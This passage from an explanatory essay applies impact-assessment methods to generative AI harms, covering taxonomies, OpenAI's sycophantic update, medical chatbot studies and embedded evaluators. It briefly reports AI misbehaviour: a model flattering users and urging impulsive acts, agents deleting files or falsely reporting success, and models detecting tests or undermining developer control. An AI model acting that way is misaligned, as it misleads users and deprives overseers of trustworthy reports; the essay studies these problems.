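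## Harms that fixed lists miss in generative AI, and harms they catch

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that fixed lists of AI harms fail for the same reasons as fixed lists in SIA and HIA. A developer using a list can miss a harm in two ways. The list may omit the harm. For example, the company behind the school's AI tutor may have no category for pupils who stop attempting problems on their own. Or the list may include the harm, but the developer tests for it in conditions where it doesn't occur. The company might check the tutor for false statements by asking single questions, and miss the ones it makes an hour into a conversation with a tired ten-year-old. Adding a category would fix an omission, but it would not make a test more realistic.

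### A list made from complaints

Most lists of AI harms come from experts or from other lists. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, instead built one from what people wrote on Reddit, a website of discussion forums. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, dated from January 2025 to June 2026. They used one of Google's Gemini models to pick out about 575,000 posts on AI harms and turn them into a taxonomy:

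1. The model extracted the main ideas from each post, such as "API token leaks", which gave 1.6 million ideas.
2. It merged duplicates in batches until 43,000 ideas remained.
3. It sorted the 20,000 most common ideas into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.
4. It assigned each post to the categories that fitted.

The researchers did not give the model an existing taxonomy to start from, although it had probably come across some in its training. Two of them then checked whether the new list covered each of the 24 subdomains in MIT's AI risk repository:

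| Coverage by the Reddit list | MIT subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 | Fraud and scams, overreliance on AI |
| Partial | 8 | Cyberattacks and weapons (the Reddit list has only cyberattacks) |
| None | 3 | Concentration of power, environmental harm, the welfare of AI systems |

Some posts mentioned the missing subjects, but too few for the model to form a category from them. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. People notice when a chatbot loses their work, but they can seldom connect a company's growing power or a distant power station's emissions to anything that happens to them. Someone who had used a chatbot to design a weapon would be unlikely to post about it. A developer who relied only on users' complaints would therefore miss some of the most serious harms on the experts' list.

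Experts missed some harms too. Rowe and colleagues name four that they say the MIT list lacks: unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, companies training models on people's data without proper consent, extra work for staff whose employers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. But in their own comparison, they place the first two under MIT headings about the quality of employment and the devaluation of human effort. They also place complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, including complaints about premature adoption, partly under "competitive dynamics", which leaves only the grief without an MIT heading.

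Whether a list omits a harm depends partly on how broadly someone reads its headings. "Decline in employment quality" could cover a delivery driver's unpredictable pay, but an assessor might read that heading without thinking of delivery drivers. The researchers also checked coverage in only one direction, so they did not count how many of their 47 subcategories the MIT list lacks.

#### Grief for a discontinued model

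About 8,500 of the posts, or 1.5%, were about losing an AI companion or a familiar chatbot. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller peaks coincided with changes at Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Some people wrote as if a friend had died. One person said they had never wanted an AI friend and just missed the old model's tone, and they thought users should be able to choose the tone.

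The 1994 matrix for SIA might have prevented this omission. One of its four columns is for a project's closure, so an assessor working through it would have had to consider what happens to people when something they rely on goes away. The MIT repository records whether a risk arises before or after deployment, but has no separate stage for withdrawal.

#### How reliable the Reddit list is

The data are noisy. The researchers checked 100 posts, half of which the model had flagged as being about AI harms. Their results imply that 15 of the 50 flagged posts were not about AI harms and that the model missed one relevant post among the other 50. They report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts. That figure is probably too high, because half the posts they checked were flagged, while the model flagged only about one in ten in the full collection. If one in 50 of the unflagged posts was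 relevant, the model missed about 100,000 posts and found only around 80% of the relevant ones, though a single missed post is too little evidence for a precise estimate.

User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, and much of it consisted of routine complaints about products. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general population. A ten-year-old with a bad tutor probably won't post there. Rowe and colleagues therefore describe their taxonomy as a way to find concerns that deserve closer study, not as a complete list of them.

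### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The company explained what it had tested in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where sycophancy means trying too hard to please the user:

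| Check before release | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | They did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
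| Hands-on testing by expert staff | How the model behaved in practice | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although the company already knew about the risk. Staff had discussed it for some time, OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. This case differs from the reservoir and the healers' plants, which nobody had considered. More brainstorming might have achieved little, because nobody had turned the known risk into a test that could stop a release.

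Testers who simply talked to the model came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI overruled them because the automated tests and the user trial looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. This is some evidence for open-ended testing, but it is a single case that the company described in hindsight. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI did not report how often that happens.

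The case also suggests that asking users is not enough. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it believes this contributed to the problem. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but not what happened when they acted on it. A person might be delighted when a chatbot praises their plan to leave a steady job, then regret leaving two months later. An assessor would have to ask about such effects, and probably wait for them to appear.

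### Medical advice, with and without the patient

Bad medical advice is already on many lists of AI harms, and developers have plenty of medical exams to test for it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026, investigated whether good results on such tests carry over to ordinary people who use a chatbot. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*.)

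Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who imagined themselves in up to two scenarios each. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

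The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
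| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming one correctly were 1.76 times theirs.

Much of the information got lost in conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario. People often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model had suggested a relevant condition, people often did not include it in their answer. The suggestions were a poor guide, since only about a third of them were right.

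The models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions did not reveal these problems. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compares people's results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. MedQA is a test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not show which conditions real people would find hard.

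Bean and colleagues measured decisions about imaginary illnesses, whereas someone in real pain might take more care or might panic. They collected the data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but did not know whether people using those models would also do better.

People in the control group, who did not use chatbots, chose the right action no more often than those who did, so the fall from 56% to 44% is not evidence that chatbots led people to choose the wrong action. The Interorganizational Committee defines an impact by comparing the futures with and without a project. By that definition, the study found that chatbots had no effect on people's choice of action but harmed their understanding of what might be wrong, and a test of the model alone could not have shown either result.

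#### The same model for different users

Results also vary with who uses the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew which symptoms to mention and could judge the replies. But the trial and the study by Bean and colleagues used different cases, so medical training may not explain the whole difference between their results.

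More expertise does not remove the risk, however. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on questions about skin conditions, without warning them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model improved their accuracy, but its mistakes also misled them.

Listing all three studies under "medical advice" would hide differences that matter to an evaluator, much as recording the arrival of 500 construction workers in the same cell of the 1994 matrix would hide whether they came to a town or a city. A hospital would need to know how its own doctors respond to wrong answers, while the company behind a public chatbot would need to know what people leave out when they describe their symptoms.

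#### When a test makes a model look worse

An unrealistic test can also exaggerate a problem. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test was like an exam. The chatbot had to choose A, B, C or D, could use only the information in the message and could not wait for answers to its own questions.

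The researchers tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, first in a similar format and then with messages like those a patient might write. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the first format to 70.1% with the second. The format mattered much more in the case of a severe asthma attack. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in only 4 of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were correct in all 25 trials with both formats.

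This does not show that the product was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They used language models to write the scenarios and judge the free-text answers, and each simulated patient sent only one message. When they removed the exam rules from the original study's prompts, some models improved and others got worse. Their evidence is enough to cast doubt on the 51.6% figure, but not to replace it.

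Together with Bean and colleagues' results, this means that evaluators have to study real use, because they cannot correct for an unrealistic test by assuming that real use is always worse.

#### Long conversations

Self-harm is one of the most familiar entries on lists of AI harms, and OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for it. But the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

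A benchmark that scores one prompt and one answer at a time would not detect this, no matter how many self-harm prompts it included. OpenAI has since written tests based on long conversations, and estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them. More recently, OpenAI said that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

### Repairing a list with incidents

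Comparing a list with reports of harm that has already happened can make it more realistic. According to Rowe and colleagues, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has gathered more than 17,000 incidents from the news, and the AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources.

Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, drew up categories of risk from five guides on AI and children by psychologists and child-safety organisations, then searched two incident databases for anything missing. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted categories that the experts had already named. This is fairly weak evidence in favour of experts' lists, because the final list has only six categories, including "privacy" and "mental health", and it is hard to think of an incident that would fit none of them. Kong also notes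 that the databases tend to contain extreme cases, which experts are probably least likely to forget.

The incidents were more useful for writing tests. Kong used 13 incidents in which pupils or students talked to an AI system, and had a language model write five harmful requests based on each. Kong gave these 65 requests, along with 65 harmless ones, to three versions of Llama Guard, a program that developers use to filter unsafe messages. The filters caught only 48–51% of the harmful requests. For example, all three let through a request for the answers to science questions before an exam.

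Llama Guard was trained using a general taxonomy of safety risks, so it may not have learned to treat cheating as a harm. Some teachers might also disagree that every such request is unsafe, and Kong acknowledges that the definition is vague and that educators should help settle it. Of the 65 harmful requests, 37 were about cheating and only 12 were about pupils failing to think for themselves. A school worried about pupils becoming dependent on its tutor would learn little from the result, because dependence usually develops over many harmless requests.

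Incident reports help a developer write tests that resemble real use, but the tests will miss the kinds of harm that the reports miss. For example, a newspaper will report that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm themselves, but probably not that 30 pupils in one class have become slightly worse at fractions.

### The four objections to lists, applied to AI

The evidence from AI does not bear equally on the four objections to SIA lists.

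#### Omission

The evidence clearly supports the objection that fixed lists are incomplete. The MIT list had no category for grief over a discontinued model, and OpenAI's required tests did not cover flattery. But evaluators would not necessarily miss fewer harms without a list, since the taxonomy built from Reddit posts also had gaps.

Interviews would also miss some harms because they are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million users, but an evaluator who interviewed users at random would need to speak to about 2,000 people for a 95% chance of meeting even one. A developer whose list includes "emotional reliance" can instead search for such cases or write tests for them.

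#### Mistaking a process for an impact

This objection has the strongest support. Vanclay's complaint about SIA variables in *Conceptualising social impacts* also applies to a model's score. The score measures what the model produces, but people may ignore a bad answer, misunderstand a good one or never give the model enough information to help them. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but most people who used them did not name one.

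The usual defence of process measures still applies, though. Testing a model on its own is cheap, and a developer can repeat the test after every update. The results also help developers locate the problem. Because the models gave the right medical answers when tested alone, developers can concentrate on getting them to ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. Better conversations would not have helped much if the models had answered poorly on their own.

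#### Experts choosing alone

The evidence is mixed. Reddit users' complaints included everyday problems that experts had overlooked or put under very broad headings. But users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model, while the company's expert testers had doubts about it. Experts also sometimes disagree with one another. When OpenAI asked mental health clinicians to judge its models' answers, the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time.

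None of this tests whether affected people should have a say. It would be misleading to say that the Reddit users participated, because they did not know that researchers would turn their posts into a taxonomy and had no control over which categories a Gemini model chose.

#### False completeness

OpenAI's decision to release the flattering update looks like an example. Most results from the company's several kinds of tests were good, and managers gave them more weight than the testers' unease. They might have hesitated if the results had come with a note that nobody had measured sycophancy.

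However, OpenAI did not say that anyone believed the tests covered everything. Managers may have known about the gap and decided that users' approval made up for it. The fault-tree experiments would be easy to adapt to AI. Researchers could give product managers the same test results, tell only half of them which harms nobody had tested, and compare their release decisions.

### Whether lists can keep up

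Defenders of lists can reply that a list need not stay fixed. If it lacks something, someone can add it. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, part of its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for the version of ChatGPT's default model from August, before these tests existed, and for an update in October:

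| Category | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Average of the 11 older categories | 81.0% | 86.4% |

(The scores are the percentages of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules. The last row is a simple average of the published scores.)

The two new categories started far behind the older ones and overtook them. This suggests that developers fix what they measure, which is a good reason to add a harm to the list. But the improvement was smaller than the scores imply, because OpenAI built the new tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. The share of bad answers fell by about 90% in the mental health test, while the company estimated a smaller but still large fall of 65% in difficult conversations with real users.

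OpenAI was slow to update its tests, however. It withdrew the flattering model in April 2025, when its staff were already researching emotional reliance, and announced in May that it would add tests for sycophancy. Tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies became standard about six months after the withdrawal. In the meantime, the company launched GPT-5, a version of which later scored 27% on the mental health test. Even a quick fix can come late when a product has so many users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the flattering update.

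These products can change a lot in six months. In early 2026, Rowe and colleagues found a steep rise in posts about the privacy and security of AI agents, soon after companies released agents that could operate people's computers. One person said an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away. Others described agents that reported success when they had done nothing. Users may not notice that kind of failure for weeks, which delays their complaints and any list of harms based on them.

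Better monitoring could shorten the delay. The computing for the whole Reddit study cost about $3,500, so a large developer could easily repeat it every month. The researchers say grief over discontinued models was visible in their data within days, but they found it in retrospect, using a category the model had derived from all 18 months of posts. They did not test whether their method would have flagged it in August 2025, when the category did not yet exist and nobody knew whether the complaints would last.

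Updating a list also makes results harder to compare over time, as OpenAI warned about its own measurements. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old categories and running each new test on older models, as OpenAI did with its August version, but only while someone still has access to those models.

A more serious limitation of fixed lists is that new harms usually get added only after people have suffered them. That may be tolerable for a flattering chatbot, which OpenAI withdrew within days, but not for help with a chemical weapon. Developers should therefore keep listing severe harms before they happen, even if this means testing for some that never occur.

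There are also harms that no new test category would catch. Grief over a discontinued model results from the company's decision to withdraw it, even if the model answered every prompt perfectly. OpenAI's emotional reliance category covers what a model says to people who are attached to it, but not the company's treatment of them. OpenAI had already seen how users reacted when it first withdrew GPT-4o, but posts about grief still surged when it retired the model for good in February 2026. To reduce this harm, a developer would have to assess the withdrawal by finding out who relied on the model and what notice or alternatives they needed.

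## How a general-purpose model differs from a dam or a road

Practitioners developed SIA and HIA largely for projects with a specific location, neighbours, a single developer, a construction date and a long life afterwards. A general-purpose model differs on nearly every count, which makes it harder to assess than a road in some ways and easier in others. For example, a company that closes a mine knows which town will suffer, but when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the people who would miss it were scattered across the world, and most had never met.

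### No site and no neighbours

Scoping for the bypass can start with a map. Noise and traffic fade with distance, so marking the route gives the assessor a first list of people to talk to. Distance is little help in scoping a model, because its users may live anywhere and it also affects people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose letter a manager asks a chatbot to summarise. The developer has to think of such people without a local area to survey.

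The baseline is also harder to establish. An assessor can count lorries before the bypass opens, but many pupils were already asking a chatbot for help before the school bought its AI tutor. Comparing them with pupils from 2021 would mix the tutor's effects with those of other AI products released since.

Dispersal has one large advantage, though. The Interorganizational Committee's method of forecasting from similar places is hard to apply to a dam because close matches are rare, but a thousand fairly similar schools might buy the same AI tutor. Unlike a dam builder, the company could also assign sites at random. It could pick 40 schools, randomly choose 20 to start in September and 20 to start a year later, and compare the pupils in the meantime.

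Participation is the hardest part of impact assessment to apply to a general-purpose model. Residents near the bypass can tell an assessor who else uses a path, but chatbot users mostly don't know one another and have no village meeting to agree on what to ask for. Berger covered his region by visiting 35 communities, whereas a developer has to rely on samples of users and on organisations such as teachers' unions and patients' groups, which represent only some of the people affected. Follow-up is difficult for similar reasons. Someone who gave up on the tutor in March because it upset them won't be among the users the company surveys in June.

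### Uses that nobody specified

Drivers sometimes use a road in ways its planners did not expect, but its purpose is still travel. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* what evaluators lose when a system has no set purpose. Evaluators of software that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, by contrast, know what it should do and what kinds of data it will receive, and a second team with the same data can reproduce their results.

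Developers train a general-purpose model mainly to predict text, but people use it for other tasks. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, which Wang and colleagues say often have only a tenuous link to performance at a real job. Results are also hard to reproduce, because the instructions and extra training a company adds can change how the model behaves.

If a developer scoped an assessment by listing 50 uses, 20 kinds of user and 10 languages, it would have 10,000 combinations to assess, compared with 120 cells in the 1994 matrix for SIA. At one working day per combination, one person would need about 40 years, and people would find new uses during that time. Each use also has its own baseline. For the tutor, it is the help pupils get with homework now, and for a contract-drafting tool, it is how often lawyers make mistakes.

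Nobody can consult the people affected by a use that nobody has thought of, so follow-up has to find some of the effects that an assessment could predict for a road. The committee considered monitoring particularly necessary for projects and programmes that lacked detailed information or were highly uncertain. If adequate monitoring was impossible, it wanted any mitigation agreement to acknowledge the uncertainty. A developer could apply that advice by telling schools which kinds of use it has not tested.

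### Thousands of deployers

One organisation usually proposes a dam, and it must answer for the assessment. The school's tutor involves at least a model developer, a product company and the school, and each can blame the others. Under US product liability law, the maker of a component is generally liable only if the component is or becomes defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into the product. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule depends on being able to tell the component from the product, which is difficult once another company has retrained the model for its own purposes.

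A model developer has more control over its product after deployment than a cement manufacturer, which nobody asks to assess a bypass. The developer might say that its position is similar, but it can change the model behind every school's tutor overnight, while the manufacturer cannot alter the cement after the road opens. A few large developers also supply most of the market. Wang and colleagues therefore reject the idea that developers should be exempt from responsibility for what happens later.

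Having many deployers also creates harms that none of them can detect alone. Suppose five employers use software that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the five programs make unrelated mistakes, one qualified applicant in 100,000 will be rejected by all five employers. If all five programs run on the same model and make the same mistakes, one in ten will be. Each employer's own assessment would show a 10% error rate in both cases.

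Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, want developers to disclose which organisations they supply, partly so that auditors can look for this kind of pattern. In SIA, the problem is known as cumulative impacts, which add up across projects regardless of who undertakes them, and the committee told assessors to estimate them. An assessor of a road can at least look up the other projects planned nearby, but there is seldom a public record of which employers use the same model.

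### Frequent updates

A road that opens in 2027 will be much the same in 2047, but an AI tutor can change during a single study. Suppose the company behind the tutor updates it every six weeks, and an assessor follows the pupils for a 40-week school year. With six updates during the study, the result will be an average over seven versions of the tutor, and the school may not use any of them the following year.

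This affects every step of the assessment. During scoping, the assessor has to decide how much the tutor can change before it counts as a different product. A baseline measured against the old version is useful only if the company keeps that version running for comparison. Parents who accepted the tutor in September have not accepted the version that replaces it in November, but few would want to attend a meeting about updates every six weeks.

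SIA offers a reasonable compromise. The committee wanted assessors to examine each change to a proposal separately, but usually on a smaller scale than the original assessment. A company could run a short set of tests on every update and ask schools to reassess only if the results changed or the tutor gained a new function.

### Deliberate misuse

A drunk driver misuses a road without looking for the weakest point in its crash barrier, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a crime may try hundreds of wordings until one works. The victim may have no connection to the product, and assessors can't consult the offenders in focus groups. Publishing the findings, which SIA practitioners regard as good practice, may even help offenders.

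For deliberate misuse, the baseline is what the offender could do without the model. Wang and colleagues propose tracing a "risk chain", which is like an impact pathway for an intended harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from a malicious intention to an idea, genetic data, a live pathogen, laboratory testing and release. At each step, the evaluator asks what currently stops people and whether AI would remove that obstacle. Limits on access to laboratories will probably still work, but leaving details out of published papers may not. AI might also help people get round controls on dangerous materials by suggesting ordinary substitutes.

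Misuse is still the clearest case for requiring developers to work through a list of risks, like the four named in the EU's Code of Practice, before release.

### Where AI is easier to assess

A developer can test a general-purpose model in a million trial conversations before releasing it, which has no equivalent for a dam. But a clean result from these trials is limited evidence that the model is safe. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests whether AI models behave deceptively. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is insufficient. Some of the worst risks may arise before release, while the developer is using the model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. And some models can detect that they are being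 tested, which may affect how they behave.

SIA practitioners would recognise the complaint about timing, since they count impacts from the first rumour of a project. They would not have met the last problem in quite this form, because when they assess a project such as a bridge, only the people involved may behave differently when an assessor is watching.

AI products can also record how people use them. The council has to pay someone to stand by the bypass and count children, while the tutor's company can store every pupil's questions. These logs would be a good way to find unexpected uses, but they don't show what happened after the pupil closed the laptop, and the school may have no right to see them. Privacy is also a concern, because ten-year-olds tell chatbots more personal things than a traffic survey would record.

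General-purpose models have the advantage that developers can change them quickly. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users, whereas a council that regrets building a road usually has to keep it. A company can also test a mitigation in half of the schools that use its model and drop it if it fails. A developer loses these options once it publishes a model for anyone to download, because it cannot recall the copies.

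Withdrawing a product does not always undo its effects, either. The committee gave the example of Morgan City, Louisiana, which called itself the shrimp capital of the world in the 1950s. Its workers moved into offshore oil over the next two decades. When the price of oil collapsed in the 1980s, they could not return to shrimping because the processing plants had closed and most of the boats had rotted or left. A school that ends its homework club when it buys the tutor could have a similar problem if the company later shuts the tutor down.

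### How new the problem is

The 1994 guidelines also cover proposals that have no site. Their baseline instructions state that a construction project has a geographical area, but that for programmes, policies and technology assessments the people concerned may be "a more dispersed collection" of publics, interest groups, organisations and institutions. Assessing a whole technology was already a familiar idea in Washington, where Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. HIA practitioners have also studied national policies, including in Sweden and Scotland.

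Impact assessment therefore has something to offer AI, even though a model has no neighbours, but the precedent is limited. Immediately after the sentence about dispersed publics, the committee set out what a baseline should cover, from settlement history to housing, for construction projects and for programmes and policies with a location. It had noticed the difficulty that AI developers now face, but it gave no equivalent baseline for proposals without a location.

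Intentional misuse and updates every six weeks are newer problems for assessors. A government may amend a policy every few years, and some people will look for loopholes in it, but assessors rarely had to deal with changes or misuse at this pace.

### Strategic assessment and tiering

Planners have a partial solution for proposals that are too broad to study at a single site. In a strategic assessment, assessors study a policy, plan or programme before anyone proposes individual projects. A government that wants 30 bypasses could instead assess each one separately, but by then it would already have chosen roads over railways, and it would not revisit that choice in any single town's study. With tiering, assessors deal once with what the projects have in common, and each local study refers back to that work and concentrates on its own site.

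The national study for the 30 bypasses might compare roads with railways, estimate how much trade a high street usually loses, and set a standard for noise barriers. The town's assessor could then spend the available time on the footpath to the school.

Tiering works badly if each study leaves an issue to the other. The national assessors might leave school journeys to the towns, while a town's assessor assumes that a national safety standard has dealt with them. The broad study can also go out of date. Under 2023 amendments to NEPA, an agency could rely on a programme-level study for five years without re-evaluating it, unless substantial new circumstances or information arose. An AI study that reached that five-year limit in December 2026 would have been written before ChatGPT existed.

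For AI, the developer's tests of the model would be the broad study, and the school's assessment of its AI tutor would be the local one. Tests by the company that makes the tutor would fall in between. Each would cover things the others cannot. For example, the developer can test whether the model helps people make weapons, which a school could not do, and the school can find out which pupils have no computer at home.

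#### What the school needs from the developer

The committee told assessors to work out early what information they needed from whoever was proposing the project. It warned that they might receive totals when they needed a breakdown, such as the peak number of workers but not how many would be local, commuting or moving in at each phase. A school would need comparable information about its tutor:

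| From the road's builder | From the tutor's company or the model's developer |
|---|---|
| Route and design | Which model the tutor runs on, and with what instructions and filters |
| Construction schedule | Dates of updates, and notice before a model is withdrawn |
| Workforce by phase and origin | Test results by age, language and subject |
| Experience with similar roads | Complaints and incidents at other schools |
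| A monitoring agreement | Access to usage records, and a named person who will act on reports |

The breakdown can matter a great deal. Suppose the developer reports that the tutor gives a wrong hint 3% of the time. In the test, 90% of the questions were in English, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% were in other languages, with an error rate of 12%. A school where half of the questions are in other languages should then expect an error rate of 7% (half of 2% plus half of 12%), which it could not calculate from the 3% alone. The actual rate may still differ, because real ten-year-olds may phrase their questions differently from the people who wrote the test.

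A government running a road programme can require its own departments to share their work, but a school has much less power over the developer of an AI model in another country. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on them, but not to schools that only use those products.

The school also needs to give the developer information. Raman and colleagues want deployers to disclose what they use a system for, which social groups its users belong to, and how it stores and uses personal histories. They also want developers to study how their training decisions affect fairness in later uses, or to release enough information for outsiders to do so. They acknowledge that recording people's group membership can expose them to surveillance, and suggest that only auditors and public agencies might see the demographic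 data. They also worry about burdening small organisations. A primary school with one part-time technician would need help to do all of this.

### What tests on the model can show

Tiering is worthwhile only if deployers can learn something useful from the developer's study, and Wang and colleagues doubt that they can. They argue that evaluating a model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because these depend on the users, the organisation and the task. Their example is SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm.

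They also think that rules aimed at models tend to rely on whatever regulators can measure, such as the amount of computing used in training. That amount is easy to check but a poor guide to harm, much like the number of homes that triggers a health impact assessment under some English planning rules. Companies can also design around such rules. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which change genes at random and may be no safer.

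Raman and colleagues agree that nobody can define a fair outcome for a model with no particular use. A model trained never to produce racist language, for instance, might become useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people from buying homes because of their race. But they see more value in testing the model. A deployer who learns that it performs worse for some groups knows where to look, and artificial prompts that differ in one detail can help isolate a cause.

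Their solution is to combine methods with different weaknesses. They sort evaluations by whether they happen before or after deployment, use real or artificial data, and involve insiders or outsiders. Insiders typically run a benchmark before deployment on artificial data, so it misses harms that depend on the setting. Incident reports come from outsiders after deployment and use real data, but they miss harms that no individual notices, such as a group gradually disappearing from the stories a model writes.

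Both papers rest on argument and examples, and neither measures how often tests on a model miss a harm that later occurs. The medical study by Bean and colleagues supports Wang and colleagues, since models that did well on their own did little to help the public. But Wang and colleagues' claim does not hold for every kind of harm, as they partly recognise. They would accept rules on the technology itself if rules on its use were impractical, if the harm was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Possible examples include filters against sexual images of real people and some measures against biological weapons.

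A developer's tests are more informative about impacts that depend less on the setting. For example, a model that gives out instructions for making a pathogen is dangerous in much the same way in every country, so the developer can test for this. Whether an AI tutor discourages pupils depends largely on how the pupils and their teacher respond to it. A bad test result might justify rejecting the tutor, but a good one would not show that it was safe to use.

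### Who chooses the assessor and who sees the evidence

The developer of a project usually pays for its social impact assessment, which gives the assessor a reason to go easy on the project. Outsiders can often check the assessment by reading the report and visiting the affected town. With AI, much of the evidence is inside the company. An outsider can test a released chatbot, but cannot see how the company trained it, what went wrong in internal tests or how staff use stronger models that the public cannot try.

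Companies have started to give a few outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff received company equipment and workspace.

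METR had much less to work with for its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The reviewers relied on documents, including five passages missing from the public version, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Their tasks vary considerably:

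| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
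| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) made the same criticism but welcomed the choice of assessors. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, and cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

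#### What the assessors may publish

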